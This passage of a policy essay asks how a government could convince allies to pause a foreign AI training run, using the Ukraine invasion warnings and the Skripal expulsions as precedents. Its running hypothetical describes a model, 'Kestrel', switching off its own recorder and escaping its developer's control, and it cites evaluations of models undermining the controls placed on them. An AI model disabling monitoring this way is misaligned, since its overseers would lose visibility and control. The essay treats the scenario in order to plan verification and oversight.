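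Daley also suggests that governments and companies test ways of evading inspection before they negotiate. A panel that both sides trusted would publish the conclusions and the margin of error but keep the methods secret. This could stop opponents from presenting every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless. His precedent is discouraging for an emergency, because scientists spent two decades preparing the verification system for the nuclear test ban. Allies who already share intelligence could start sooner, with a joint exercise on one of their own data centres.

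Before asking for access, the ally can weaken the loop by deciding how much proof it needs. If a 4 per cent chance of danger justifies a two-week pause, the ally does not need an inspection that removes all doubt. It can ask for only the few facts that might move its estimate across that threshold, so the host has less to fear from agreeing.

### Rights of access that already exist

Most arrangements for testing another country's models are voluntary. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. An international network of institutes has since held joint exercises to compare test methods. These arrangements give specialists useful experience of working together, but no institute can use them to demand a model that a developer or its government wants to withhold, as Britain found in September 2026.

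An ally may also find the American institute harder to rely on than it was in 2024. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the institute, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. The institute's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If CAISSI confirmed a White House warning about Kestrel, the ally would have to ask whether CAISSI's specialists had been free to disagree.

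Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months, can see more than occasional testers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four groups working with OpenAI may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to its monitoring systems, depending on their task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The team will examine four questions that would suit Kestrel very well: whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

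However, these evaluators have agreements with the company and no obligations to a foreign government. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, which would help an ally judge its findings. The American companies that signed the White House's AI accord also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An ally would presumably need permission to see an auditor's findings, and should ask for it now, while no particular model is in dispute.

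The European Commission has the strongest legal power to examine models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include those behind chatbots. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a serious risk across the European Union. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a software connection or to its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

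This power would be valuable if the warning concerned a model already on sale in Europe, but it is much less useful for Kestrel because the Act largely exempts development before a model reaches the market. The power also belongs to the Commission, so a member state would have to persuade the Commission to use it and could not count on receiving every confidential detail.

If an unfinished model is held in a data centre on the ally's soil, the ally's best legal route to it may be through the data centre's operator. Depending on the ally's laws, a court could order the operator to preserve the stored files and hand over its records without the developer's agreement. Even under a court order, the operator might be unable to provide a usable checkpoint, because customers often encrypt their files and keep the keys. Some newer chips also hide a customer's data from the operator during processing.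 The ally should find out in advance whether its data centres use such chips.

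## Warning of an attack before it happens, as over Ukraine

An ally can check what Kestrel did in last week's test, but no inspection can show what the finished model will do in six weeks. The government giving the warning has to ask for help before any harm occurs. The United States and Britain had the same difficulty from autumn 2021, when they began telling allies that Russia would invade Ukraine, until the invasion on 24 February 2022. They were right, but several allies doubted them for most of that time.

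### What allies and the public heard

*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) relies largely on officials' recollections, many of which Politico and The Washington Post collected after the invasion. By then the officials knew they had been right, so they may have played down their earlier doubts.

American agencies first became worried in April 2021, when Russia moved tens of thousands of troops towards Ukraine. Most of them soon left, but The Intercept (2022) reported that some troops and equipment stayed, which made a later mobilisation easier. In mid-October, President Joe Biden's advisers told him that a second build-up looked like preparation for war. They expected Russia to attack on several fronts that winter, capture Kyiv within days and remove Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their evidence included satellite images, intercepted messages and human sources. According to Espreso's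 *Five takeaways from The Post's examination of the road to war* (2022), American intelligence had penetrated Russia's political leadership, spy services and armed forces.

The first warnings were private. Biden shared some details with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy at the G20 summit in Rome on 30–31 October, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. A few days later, the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, briefed Zelensky in Glasgow. The CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow and warned Vladimir Putin by telephone of the consequences of an invasion. In mid-November the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, briefed the ambassadors of all 30 NATO members. Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states accepted her assessment, but French and German officials did not.

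The public campaign began on 3 December with an authorised leak to The Washington Post of satellite photographs and a forecast that Russia would attack in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. On 14 January 2022, American officials said that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack and blame Ukraine. On 28 January they revealed that Russia was moving blood supplies and building field hospitals near the border. On 3 February they described a Russian plan to film a fake atrocity, with corpses and actors playing mourners. Britain also claimed publicly that Moscow meant to install a friendly government in Kyiv. On 18 February, as Michigan Public (2022) recounted, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade and that an attack was coming within days.

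White House officials chose what they wanted to release, and intelligence specialists decided what they could release without exposing sources and methods. France and Germany asked for more proof in November, received some and remained unconvinced. Jones explains that American agencies do not usually share all their raw intelligence. However, *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) reports that the Americans and British did give European governments some raw reporting. Both accounts can be true if the Americans and British shared more as the invasion approached.

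The public saw much less. Apart from satellite images, most disclosures gave only the agencies' conclusions. When the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, described the planned atrocity film, the reporter Matthew Lee asked for the declassified evidence. Price replied that he had just delivered it, and Lee objected that Price had instead made "a series of allegations."

### Agreeing about the troops and disagreeing about Putin

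Russia barely hid its build-up, so the allies largely agreed about its capability (what its army could do). In Brussels they disagreed about its intention (what Putin had decided to do with the army). Some representatives thought the troops were there for an exercise, others thought Putin was bluffing to extract concessions, and others thought he might order a limited attack.

Some preparations are better evidence of intention than others. Tanks near a border are almost as likely in a bluff as before an invasion, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Stored blood is stronger evidence because it spoils and adds little to a bluff. With invented figures, if a country would stockpile blood before 60 per cent of invasions but in only 10 per cent of bluffs, the likelihood ratio is 6. Hot Air's *U.S. struggled to convince allies and Zelensky of risk of Ukraine invasion* (2022) quotes Haines's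 later account of another such sign, that Putin had sharply increased spending on military contingency operations and reserves while pandemic services were short of money.

The French and Germans reasonably doubted that Russia would invade, because it had too few troops to occupy Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquest to be monstrous and thought Russia had other options. This was a fair estimate of Russia's capability, but Putin's decision depended on what he believed, and American intelligence indicated that Russian leaders expected to take Kyiv in 72 hours.

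The United States correctly predicted that Putin would invade Ukraine but overestimated his army. The Intercept (2022) reported in October that US intelligence had expected Kyiv to fall within a week or two at most, and that the administration had secretly withdrawn some intelligence personnel from Ukraine as a result. Allies should therefore judge separately whether an attack will happen and whether it will succeed, because a source may be reliable on one question but not the other.

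Zelensky had different reasons for doubt. He found the early warnings too vague and wondered why the United States had not sent more powerful weapons if the danger was so urgent. His foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, asked American officials for details in November and got none. Zelensky also feared that talk of war would wreck the economy, and that mobilising the army would let Putin claim that Ukraine was the aggressor.

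His public scepticism therefore did not reliably show what Ukraine's government believed. On 20 November the head of its military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, predicted an attack in January or February. An ally might similarly dismiss the warning about Kestrel in public to avoid alarming investors while its officials quietly drafted an order to suspend the chips. The government giving the warning can learn more by asking the ally in private what it is preparing.

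### How much Iraq mattered

The false claims about Iraq's weapons affected how people received the warnings about Ukraine. Tooze, in *Chartbook 199*, describes the memory of 2002 and 2003 as a shadow over events, and he finds the same point in Politico's interviews with American officials. Russian officials regularly mentioned Iraq to discredit the disclosures, and sceptical journalists raised it too.

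But the Iraq failure does not explain well which governments believed the warning. Canada had refused to join the Iraq war but accepted Haines's assessment. Italy had supported the war politically, yet its leader thought an invasion of Ukraine implausible. Britain shared the blame for the Iraq failure, but it had its own intelligence on Russia and reached the same conclusion as the Americans. Most of the objections in Brussels were specific ones about the number of troops and what Putin stood to gain.

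The intelligence failure over Iraq probably made allies ask for more proof, and gave those who already doubted the forecast a respectable reason to keep doubting. It had less influence on their view of Putin. Ukraine had also seen Russian troops come and go since 2014, and the build-up of April 2021 had ended without an attack. Those recent false alarms may have mattered more to Kyiv than the Iraq failure almost twenty years earlier.

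### What the warnings changed

The warnings did not prevent the invasion, but Jones argues that they delayed it, because exposure forced Putin to rework his plans. He bases this mainly on a theory of how uncertainty slows an opponent's decisions, and cites no Russian records that show a delay. Dylan and Maguire leave the question to future historians with access to Russian sources. They also mention another possible reason for the timing. According to a Western intelligence report, China had asked Russia to wait until the Beijing Winter Olympics ended on 20 February.

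The disclosures did more to weaken Russia's excuses for war. Officials called this "prebuttal", refuting a false story before anyone told it. When Russian outlets circulated dubious footage of Ukrainian attacks, independent analysts quickly showed that it was unreliable. The American warnings may have made the analysts more alert, but the footage was also badly made.

The effect on allied preparation is harder to judge. After about a month of briefings in late 2021, the United States and the allies who doubted its forecast still disagreed about it, but they agreed to start planning in case it was right. The US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, recalled offering to take diplomacy seriously if the allies took planning seriously, according to LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022). That planning helped several governments agree on sanctions shortly before the invasion.

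Germany shows how limited the change was. In December its new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, was still calling the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia a private business project. By mid-February he was warning Moscow of serious consequences, but he would not publicly threaten to cancel the pipeline, or send lethal weapons, until Russia recognised Ukraine's breakaway regions and invaded. Dylan and Maguire think the disclosures put pressure on hesitant allies, but that other factors also influenced Germany. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* questioned how effective the disclosures had been. Much of the allied response came after 24 February, when the invasion was the strongest reason to act.

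The most useful precedent for Kestrel may be that the allies agreed to plan despite their differing views. An ally that puts the danger at 2 per cent has no reason to suspend the chips. It could still preserve the data centre's records, draft the legal order and arrange a laboratory for a retest, all of which take little money or effort. If new evidence then raised its estimate to 6 per cent, it could act that day.

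### A forecast that an ally can check

Some of the American forecasts were precise enough to compare with events.

| Forecast | When and to whom | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An offensive on several fronts in early 2022 | 3 December, in public | Russia invaded on several fronts on 24 February |
| An attack on Kyiv from Belarus, using Hostomel airport to fly in troops | 12 January, privately to Zelensky | Russia attempted both on the first day |
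| A film of a fake atrocity | 3 February, in public | No film closely matching the description is known to have appeared |
| An attack around 16 or 17 February | 10 February, within the US government | The attack came a week later |
| An attack within days, perhaps on Kyiv | 18 February, in public | The attack came six days later and included Kyiv |
| The fall of Kyiv within a week or two | Around the invasion, in secret reports | Kyiv did not fall |

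The date was the hardest thing to predict. Jones describes how the administration named a date, switched to a vaguer range when nothing happened, and eventually stopped giving dates. Critics accused it of crying wolf. But a forecast that an attack may come "any day now" also has a weakness, because a day without an attack doesn't prove it wrong.

A better forecast gives a range of likely dates and a final date after which the forecaster will admit a mistake. In early February 2022 an agency might have said, "We put the chance of an invasion by the end of March at 85 per cent, most likely in the second half of February." When 17 February passed without an invasion, that would have counted only slightly against the forecast instead of making it look wrong.

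The two sides should also agree in advance on which signs would confirm or refute the forecast. Tighter monitoring by Kestrel's developer would be weak evidence of danger, because a careful developer would do the same for a harmless fault. If the model switched off its recorder in tasks where doing so freed no memory and served no other ordinary purpose, that would be stronger evidence. If the behaviour disappeared as soon as engineers corrected one faulty instruction, that would count against the warning.

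Suppose the warning government thinks the rate of the behaviour will double from 7.5 to 15 per cent of trials by week twelve. It could write: "We think there is a 70 per cent chance that the week-twelve checkpoint will switch off its recorder in at least 22 of 200 trials, using the attached instructions. Fewer than 22 will count against us." If the rate had not changed, there would be 22 or more by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and if it had doubled, there would be fewer than 22 less than 5 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent figure instead reflects the government's doubt about whether the rate will double at all.

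The ally must answer within five days, so it should be able to check at least one prediction before then. The warning government might say that the developer will copy a one-terabyte file to the rented site on Thursday night. If the ally's operator sees the transfer, the ally learns that the source knows the developer's plans, but not whether Kestrel is dangerous. Similarly, a correct prediction about Hostomel would have shown good access to Russian plans without showing that Kyiv would fall.

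The government issuing the warning should give separate probabilities for the behaviour continuing, for the developer losing control, and for serious harm if control is lost. Otherwise a sound forecast of one could lend credibility to a poor forecast of another, as the sound forecast of an attack on Kyiv did for the poor forecast of its outcome.

### Where the comparison with troops fails

In 2022, an ally that distrusted Washington could check its warnings by counting Russian tanks in satellite images that anyone could buy. A warning about what the AI model Kestrel will do is harder to check, because no image can show its future behavior and extrapolating from its earlier checkpoints is unreliable.

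American agencies were also trying to find out what Putin planned to do, and his subordinates had written some of his plans down. For Kestrel there may be no equivalent secret to steal, because even the engineers do not know how the model will behave after more training. Intercepted messages can show whether the developer intends to release the model or rent replacement chips, but they can show only what the engineers expect or fear about its behaviour.

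A government that warns allies of an AI emergency has one advantage over a government that warns of an invasion. If its testers can get a checkpoint of the model, they can run it a hundred times under different conditions, count how often it acts dangerously, and change one instruction at a time to find the cause. Nobody could test Putin's decision to go to war this way. A good test of the present model is therefore more useful than most evidence about a leader's state of mind.

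Dylan and Maguire ask whether exposing Putin's plans made it harder for him to back down without losing face. Zelensky feared that predictions of an invasion might even help to start the war. Kestrel's developer might also find it easier to stop if approached privately, since it could call the delay routine maintenance. Prebuttal could still be useful in the private briefing. If the warning government expects the developer to blame a memory fault, it should say so beforehand and suggest a test of that explanation.

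### Proving a warning that worked

Russia's invasion on 24 February 2022 ended the argument about whether it would attack. If the ally stops Kestrel in time, no comparable event will settle whether the warning was right. The developer will say that its model was always safe, and the ally will have accepted the losses from a suspension with no visible result.

Dylan and Maguire call this the risk of a self-negating prophecy, in which a warning prevents the event it predicts and so appears to have been wrong. Their example is from 1961, when Iraq claimed newly independent Kuwait and Britain sent troops to defend it. Iraq did not invade, but that alone could not show whether the troops had deterred an attack or whether none was coming. Similarly, Russia may have abandoned the fake atrocity film because of the American disclosure, or may never have intended to make it.

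If a government acts on a warning and no disaster follows, that outcome is weak evidence about whether the danger was real. After a positive retest, the ally put the probability that Kestrel was dangerous at 38 per cent. Suppose it then ordered a shutdown that removed 80 per cent of the risk, and no disaster followed. That outcome would have had an 80 per cent chance if the run was dangerous and a 100 per cent chance if it was harmless, so the probability that the run had been dangerous would fall only to 33 per cent. If the shutdown had removed all the risk, the probability would stay at 38 per cent. It would be wrong for critics to claim that the lack of a disaster proved the warning false, or for the warning government to claim that it proved the warning a success.

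The two governments can still look for evidence without waiting for a disaster. Before the suspension, they should preserve the checkpoints and logs and write down what they expect further tests to show. Specialists could then test older, unexamined checkpoints. If the warning is that the behaviour emerged in week eight and grew stronger, the checkpoints from weeks seven, eight and nine should show that pattern.

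With the developer's code and data, they could also continue training a copy on computers with no outside connection. The full run uses 60,000 chips, so the ally's 24,000 suspended chips could do one week of its training in about seventeen and a half days. This test would fit within the thirty-day suspension and show whether the behaviour changed as predicted. It would also involve a small part of the work described as dangerous in the warning, so the ally should refuse if it could not contain the model. If the predicted change did not appear, five weeks of the original training would still be untested.

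A record of earlier forecasts would also help allies judge a warning. Before each new model's release, the warning government's AI security institute could give allies sealed predictions of how the model will perform in tests. Most of those models will be released, so allies will be able to check the predictions against the results. If the institute makes 40 predictions, each with 80 per cent confidence, about 32 should be correct. If only 20 are, allies should discount its confidence when it warns about Kestrel. A good record would be only partly reassuring, since ordinary test scores are easier to predict than a rare loss of control.

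## How the Skripal evidence led to joint expulsions

Even allies that believe a warning may not act on it. Britain got an unusually quick response after a poisoning in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Within four weeks, 28 other countries had expelled Russian diplomats, although international inspectors had not yet reported on the poison and the police had not named a suspect. Britain's task was easier than warning of an invasion, because the attack had already happened. But its allies still had to decide who was responsible, and much of the evidence was secret.

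### From the poisoning to the expulsions

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in Salisbury. Skripal was a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, who had spied for Britain and moved there after a spy swap in 2010. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also became seriously ill.

Scientists at Porton Down, the British government's defence laboratory, found that the poison was a Novichok, one of a group of military nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. In *PM Commons statement on Salisbury incident* (May, 2018), she gave two plausible explanations, that the Russian state had carried out the attack or that it had lost control of the nerve agent. She gave Russia until the end of the next day to say which was true.

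Russia offered no explanation that Prime Minister Theresa May found credible. On 14 March, in *PM Commons Statement on Salisbury incident response* (May, 2018), she declared Russia culpable and gave 23 of its diplomats a week to leave. Britain had identified all 23 as undeclared intelligence officers. May had already spoken to the leaders of the United States, Germany and France, and the next day they joined her in stating that there was no plausible alternative to Russian responsibility.

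The rest of the European Union took longer. On 19 March its foreign ministers said only that they took the British assessment "extremely seriously", according to Euronews' *EU offers UK unqualified solidarity over Salisbury attack* (2018). Two days later May's national security adviser, Mark Sedwill, briefed representatives of every member state in Brussels. Bloomberg's *May Is Said to Tell Allies to Beware Russia, Expel Putin's Spies* (2018) reported that Britain was sharing secret intelligence with key allies to win expulsions, and that countries including Greece were asking for more proof.

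May presented her case to the other EU leaders at the European Council on 22 March. Agence Europe's *Europeans say only plausible option is Moscow's responsibility in Salisbury attack* reported that they debated it for three hours and went further than their foreign ministers had. The leaders agreed that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible and that there was "no plausible alternative explanation" (European Council, 2018). They also recalled the EU's ambassador from Moscow and agreed to coordinate their next steps.

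On 26 March, May announced in *PM Commons statement on European Council* (May, 2018) that 18 countries intended to expel more than 100 Russian intelligence officers. The United States alone expelled 60 and closed the Russian consulate in Seattle. Other countries joined over the next few days.

Reports of the final total differ, partly because they appeared on different days and because some include Britain or NATO. Euronews (2018) counted 27 nations and more than 140 diplomats on 28 March. A day later, Armenpress' *Number of expelled Russian diplomats exceeds 150 globally* (2018) put the total at 152 diplomats, citing the Russian news agency Interfax. David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, gave totals of 150 people and 30 countries in *From Nudge to Novichok* (Omand, 2018), but his list includes Luxembourg, which recalled its ambassador instead of expelling anyone.

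Georgia expelled one more diplomat at the end of March, which brought the total to 153 Russians expelled by 29 countries and NATO. Britain had expelled 23, the other 28 countries 123, and NATO seven from the Russian mission at its headquarters. Ukraine expelled 13, but no other ally except the United States expelled more than four, and most expelled one or two.

### The British case and what allies could check

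May gave her fullest public account of the evidence on the day of the expulsions, in *PM Commons statement on National Security and Russia* (May, 2018). The evidence had four strands, and the allies could check some much better than others.

The first was the identity of the poison. Few states could make a Novichok, so Porton Down's finding greatly shortened the list of suspects. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, had collected their own samples by 23 March. The expulsions began more than two weeks before the OPCW had results, so the allies were relying on a British laboratory.

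The second strand was intelligence that Russia had investigated ways of delivering nerve agents, probably for assassination, and had produced and stockpiled small quantities of Novichoks within the previous decade. This evidence connected the weapon most directly to the Russian state of 2018, rather than to the Soviet Union. Only allies with their own intelligence on Russia had anything to compare it with. The Times of Israel's *Britain shared ‘unprecedented’ intelligence over spy attack* (2018) quotes an unnamed British official on the "unprecedented levels of intelligence" that London had provided. The phrase describes the amount of intelligence rather than its quality, but Shashank Joshi, then an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, cites EU diplomats who found the briefings extremely convincing.

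The third was Russia's past conduct. In 2006 Alexander Litvinenko, another former Russian intelligence officer, died in London after drinking tea that contained radioactive polonium. A British public inquiry concluded ten years later that Vladimir Putin had probably approved the killing. The inquiry's report, which any ally could read, was good evidence that Russia would kill a former officer abroad, but not that it had poisoned Sergei Skripal.

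The last part of the case was the lack of a plausible alternative. Britain thought it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could make and use a Novichok, and highly unlikely that any other former Soviet republic had pursued such weapons since independence. On the possibility that an old stock had leaked, Joshi cites one of the Novichoks' developers, who said any stocks left elsewhere in the former Soviet Union would have decomposed long ago. Russia could have said it had lost some of its own. Instead, May counted at least 21 different arguments that Russia had put forward by 26 March. Some contradicted each other, such as the claims that it had never made Novichoks and that it had made and then destroyed them.

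These replies damaged Russia's credibility, but May drew too much from them. On 12 March she had called Russian responsibility "highly likely", which in British intelligence usage means about 80 to 90 per cent. Two days later she said there was "no alternative conclusion". The main new evidence was that Russia had not answered properly, but Russia might have treated a British ultimatum with contempt even if somebody had stolen the poison. EU leaders were more careful and kept to "highly likely".

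Ireland's foreign minister, Simon Coveney, was unusually frank about how his small country decided. MerrionStreet's *Tánaiste’s Statement Dáil Statements* records him telling parliament on 27 March that Ireland was "not in a position to independently verify" the British assessment. The government had listened to May and to EU countries whose large security services could check her claims. Irish officials then made their own urgent assessment, and the government expelled one diplomat.

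Relying on better-informed allies was reasonable if they had their own evidence and were not just repeating the British briefing. Coveney did not say what evidence they had, and may not have known.

He also answered people who compared the accusation with the one about Iraq's weapons. He said that nobody could deny someone had used a nerve agent against the Skripals, and that the Salisbury attack had united the EU whereas Iraq had divided it. Only the first point concerns the evidence. In 2003 it was in doubt whether Iraq had the weapons at all, but in 2018 three people were in hospital and the doubt was about who had poisoned them.

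### What came after the expulsions

The inspectors' method let countries that distrusted Britain accept part of its case. The team checked the identities of the Skripals and Bailey against official photographs and took blood from all three. It also collected samples from contaminated places in Salisbury and kept a continuous record of who held each sample, known as a chain of custody. For comparison, it took portions of the samples that British officials had already collected. Two laboratories tested the environmental samples and two others tested the medical ones, and all four found the nerve agent, according to Wilson (2018), in *OPCW Executive Council meeting*.

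On 12 April the inspectors confirmed that Britain had identified the chemical correctly and found it very pure. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) does not say who made the chemical, and the inspectors had not tried to find out. They put its name and structure in a classified report that every member state could read. Peter Wilson, Britain's OPCW representative, thought the purity pointed to a highly sophisticated laboratory. He acknowledged that neither the inspectors nor Porton Down had identified the laboratory or even the country.

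Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then claimed that one of the laboratories had found BZ, a different and less deadly chemical. The OPCW replied that an ingredient of BZ had been in a control sample, which its own laboratory had prepared to test the accuracy of the other laboratories. Because all member states had the full report, Lavrov's claim was fairly easy to refute.

An inspection of Kestrel might likewise confirm the behaviour but not its cause. The warning government should tell the ally this beforehand, so that neither side expects the inspectors to settle the whole case.

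The day after the OPCW published its summary, Britain released more of its intelligence in a letter from Sedwill to NATO's secretary general. Forces News' *Russia Poisoning* prints the letter in full. Sedwill wrote that Russia had trained special units to use chemical weapons and had studied putting nerve agents on door handles. He also wrote that GRU hackers had targeted Yulia Skripal's email accounts in 2013.

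The detail about door handles was striking because investigators had found the highest concentration of the poison on the handle of Skripal's front door. But they had announced this before Britain released the letter, so the public could not tell whether the intelligence was older than the discovery. An ally that had seen the report before the police examined the door would have had much better evidence. The Russian embassy in London dismissed the intelligence as unverifiable, according to TASS's *May adviser’s letter contains no proof of Russia’s complicity in Skripal case*. Most readers could not verify the intelligence, but it could still have been true.

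Direct evidence about the attackers took much longer. On 5 September prosecutors announced charges against two Russians who had travelled as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. The House of Commons' *Salisbury Update* (2018) reports that about 250 detectives had gone through more than 11,000 hours of security camera footage and taken more than 1,400 statements. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so no court has tested the evidence against the two men.

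Britain expelled diplomats ten days after the attack, and its allies began to do so after 22 days. The inspectors' confirmation came after 39 days and the criminal charges after 185. If the allies had insisted on the standard of proof needed to charge someone, they would have waited until September.

### How ministers overstated the laboratory's finding

On 3 April Porton Down's chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, said that his scientists had identified the poison as a Novichok but not its precise source. This was consistent with the case Britain had made to its allies, which relied on intelligence to connect the poison to Russia. But some ministers had given the impression that the scientists had identified the source.

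The foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, had done the most to create it. In March the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle asked him how Britain had found out so quickly that the poison came from Russia, and he replied that the people at Porton Down had been "absolutely categorical". His department had also posted on Twitter that the laboratory's analysis showed the nerve agent was "produced in Russia". It deleted the post after Aitkenhead spoke. May had referred to "this Russian-produced nerve agent" on 12 March, a few sentences after saying, more carefully, that it was of a type developed by Russia. Bloomberg had reported that investigators knew precisely where in Russia it was made, but did not say how they knew.

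Omand thinks that Johnson's imprecision helped Russian propagandists cast doubt on the British case, and that several Western politicians then repeated those doubts. The Labour opposition accused Johnson of misleading the public. The dispute also let Russia attack the British case without discussing the intelligence behind it.

The damage among governments seems to have been limited, and none is known to have withdrawn its expulsions. On 4 April the OPCW's executive council rejected Russia's proposal for a joint investigation by 15 votes to 6, but 17 members abstained, and it is not known how many of them the dispute influenced. The timing helped Britain, because Greece and other hesitant governments would have had a good reason to wait if Aitkenhead had given his interview on 20 March.

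A minister presenting the case against Kestrel could make the same mistake by saying that a laboratory had "proved the developer has lost control". A safer statement would separate the test result from the judgement: "Our laboratory confirmed that the model switched off its recorder. Our intelligence service thinks the developer cannot prevent this." The developer could then dispute the judgement without casting doubt on the test result.

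### Governments that expelled nobody

All 27 of Britain's EU partners accepted its assessment, but nine expelled no Russian diplomats. They were Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia. Armenpress reported that Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia were recalling their ambassadors for consultations, a milder protest than expulsion.

Austria said it wanted to keep channels to Moscow open and act as a bridge between East and West. Bulgaria's prime minister, Boyko Borisov, wanted more evidence, even though he had agreed to the summit's wording. Portugal preferred to act through the EU. Malta and Luxembourg had such small embassies in Moscow that a matching Russian expulsion could have left them with almost nobody there.

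Outside observers suspected other motives. Joshi's *How Vladimir Putin's arrogance handed Theresa May a diplomatic coup* points out that a party in Austria's government had formal ties to Putin's party, and that Russian investment was worth a fifth of Bulgaria's economic output. Cyprus was a centre for Russian money and let the Russian navy use its ports. These links may explain why these countries expelled no one, but Hungary was also close to Moscow and expelled a diplomat.

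Some countries outside the EU also did not join the expulsions. New Zealand said it would have expelled undeclared Russian intelligence officers but could not find any. Japan expelled nobody, even after it joined the other G7 foreign ministers in endorsing the British assessment. Turkey, a NATO member whose relations with Russia were improving, also took no part.

A third of Britain's EU partners agreed with the accusation but declined the request. If ten allies sign a statement that Kestrel is dangerous, the warning government should not count on ten suspensions, and should ask each ally separately what it will do.

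### Why so many countries acted so quickly

The strength of Britain's evidence seems to explain only part of the allied response. The EU's wording hardened within three days, after Sedwill's briefing and May's presentation. But all the EU leaders heard May, and a third of them did not join the expulsions.

The Litvinenko case is an even better reason to look for other causes. By July 2007, British investigators had followed a trail of polonium and prosecutors had asked Russia to hand over a named suspect. They knew more about who had killed Litvinenko than Britain said it knew about Skripal's attackers in March 2018. Allan (2018) recalls in *Managed Confrontation* that Britain expelled only four diplomats, eight months after the death, and that the EU's response was "somewhat tepid".

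Expelling diplomats was also easy and familiar. A government can do it without a new law or a trial. In Ireland, the cabinet heard the plan and Coveney's officials told the Russian ambassador on the same day. According to ABC News' *Russia-UK expulsions have targeted scores over past decades*, London and Moscow had often expelled each other's diplomats, once more than a hundred at a time. Russia predictably responded in kind, and the United States let it replace the people who had been expelled. This probably explains why the allies chose expulsions over something stronger, but not why they did more than in 2007, when expulsions were just as easy.

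The largest change since 2007 was that the allies had more quarrels of their own with Russia. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and Western governments blamed it for the downing of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine and for interfering in elections. When Germany announced its expulsions, it also cited an intrusion into its government's computer network, and Australia mentioned the airliner. Sedwill said that the United States had already been considering similar measures because of interference in its 2016 election, according to The Cipher Brief. For these governments, Salisbury was partly an occasion to take steps they already wanted to take, and the expulsions also removed people they believed were spying on them.

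Britain's early move probably also helped. Sedwill said that this time Britain had decided to assign blame and rally its allies without waiting weeks or months for the police. By the time it asked other countries to expel one or two Russians, it had expelled 23 itself, and Russia had expelled 23 British diplomats. But Britain had also acted before its allies in 2007, so moving first was not enough. The speed and size of the first step may have mattered more.

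Once many countries had joined, staying out became awkward. Coveney said that not siding with Ireland's closest partners "would put us in a strange place". Lavrov blamed the expulsions on "colossal pressure" from Washington. That explanation was convenient for him, but some governments may well have found it easier to act because the Americans did.

The evidence best explains why every EU leader accepted the accusation, but existing grievances against Russia and the small sacrifice involved better explain why most of them acted within days. A government that warns its allies about Kestrel may have strong evidence but neither of these advantages, especially if the developer comes from a country with which those allies have no quarrel.

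### Why an AI halt is harder to request

When an ally expels a Russian diplomat, Moscow usually expels one of the ally's diplomats in return. Stopping a training run at home is far more expensive. If a domestic company were running 60,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, a two-week pause would waste about $40 million of computing. The company might lose much more if a competitor released a model first. By the action threshold, if two requests would remove the same amount of harm, one that costs a hundred times as much needs a hundred times the probability of danger.

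The company could also go to court, whereas a government can expel a diplomat without giving a reason. The ally would also worry about what other countries did, because a company that stopped training alone might hand its lead to a foreign competitor. Ireland's expulsion was just as useful even though Austria expelled nobody. Anyone can see a diplomat leave, but checking that chips have stopped requires access to the data centre.

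The expulsions also differed from a halt to dangerous AI training because they were partly a message. They could express solidarity and disapproval even if Russia soon replaced its spies, whereas a halt has little value as a message if the training continues elsewhere.

Acting against Kestrel would be harder for the ally than expelling a diplomat but easier than stopping a domestic project. The developer is foreign, so the ally's voters may not mind its losses, but the data centre is a domestic business with a contract to honour. The warning government could offer to compensate the data centre, whereas Britain didn't need to compensate anyone in 2018.

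### A sequence of smaller requests

The allies of 2018 could act on incomplete evidence because Britain asked for so little. The warning government can try to copy this by dividing a large request into steps. The first should cost almost nothing, and each should produce evidence that helps the ally decide on the next. For Kestrel, the sequence could look like this:

| Request | Evidence suited to it | What the ally learns |
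|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs and checkpoints | A reasoned summary, with one detail that the data centre can confirm | Whether the rented chips are part of the run |
| Pause for two days | Log entries that the ally's specialists have read, and the number of tests that found nothing | Whether the developer will allow a test |
| Allow an inspection and a retest | A precise question, and the warning government's results for its own models | Whether the behaviour recurs and is unusual |
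| Suspend the chips for thirty days | A positive retest, and signs that the developer cannot easily rent other chips | Whether engineers can find and repair the fault |
| Shut the chips off permanently | Failed repairs, an independent review and the developer's reply | Very little, so this should come last |

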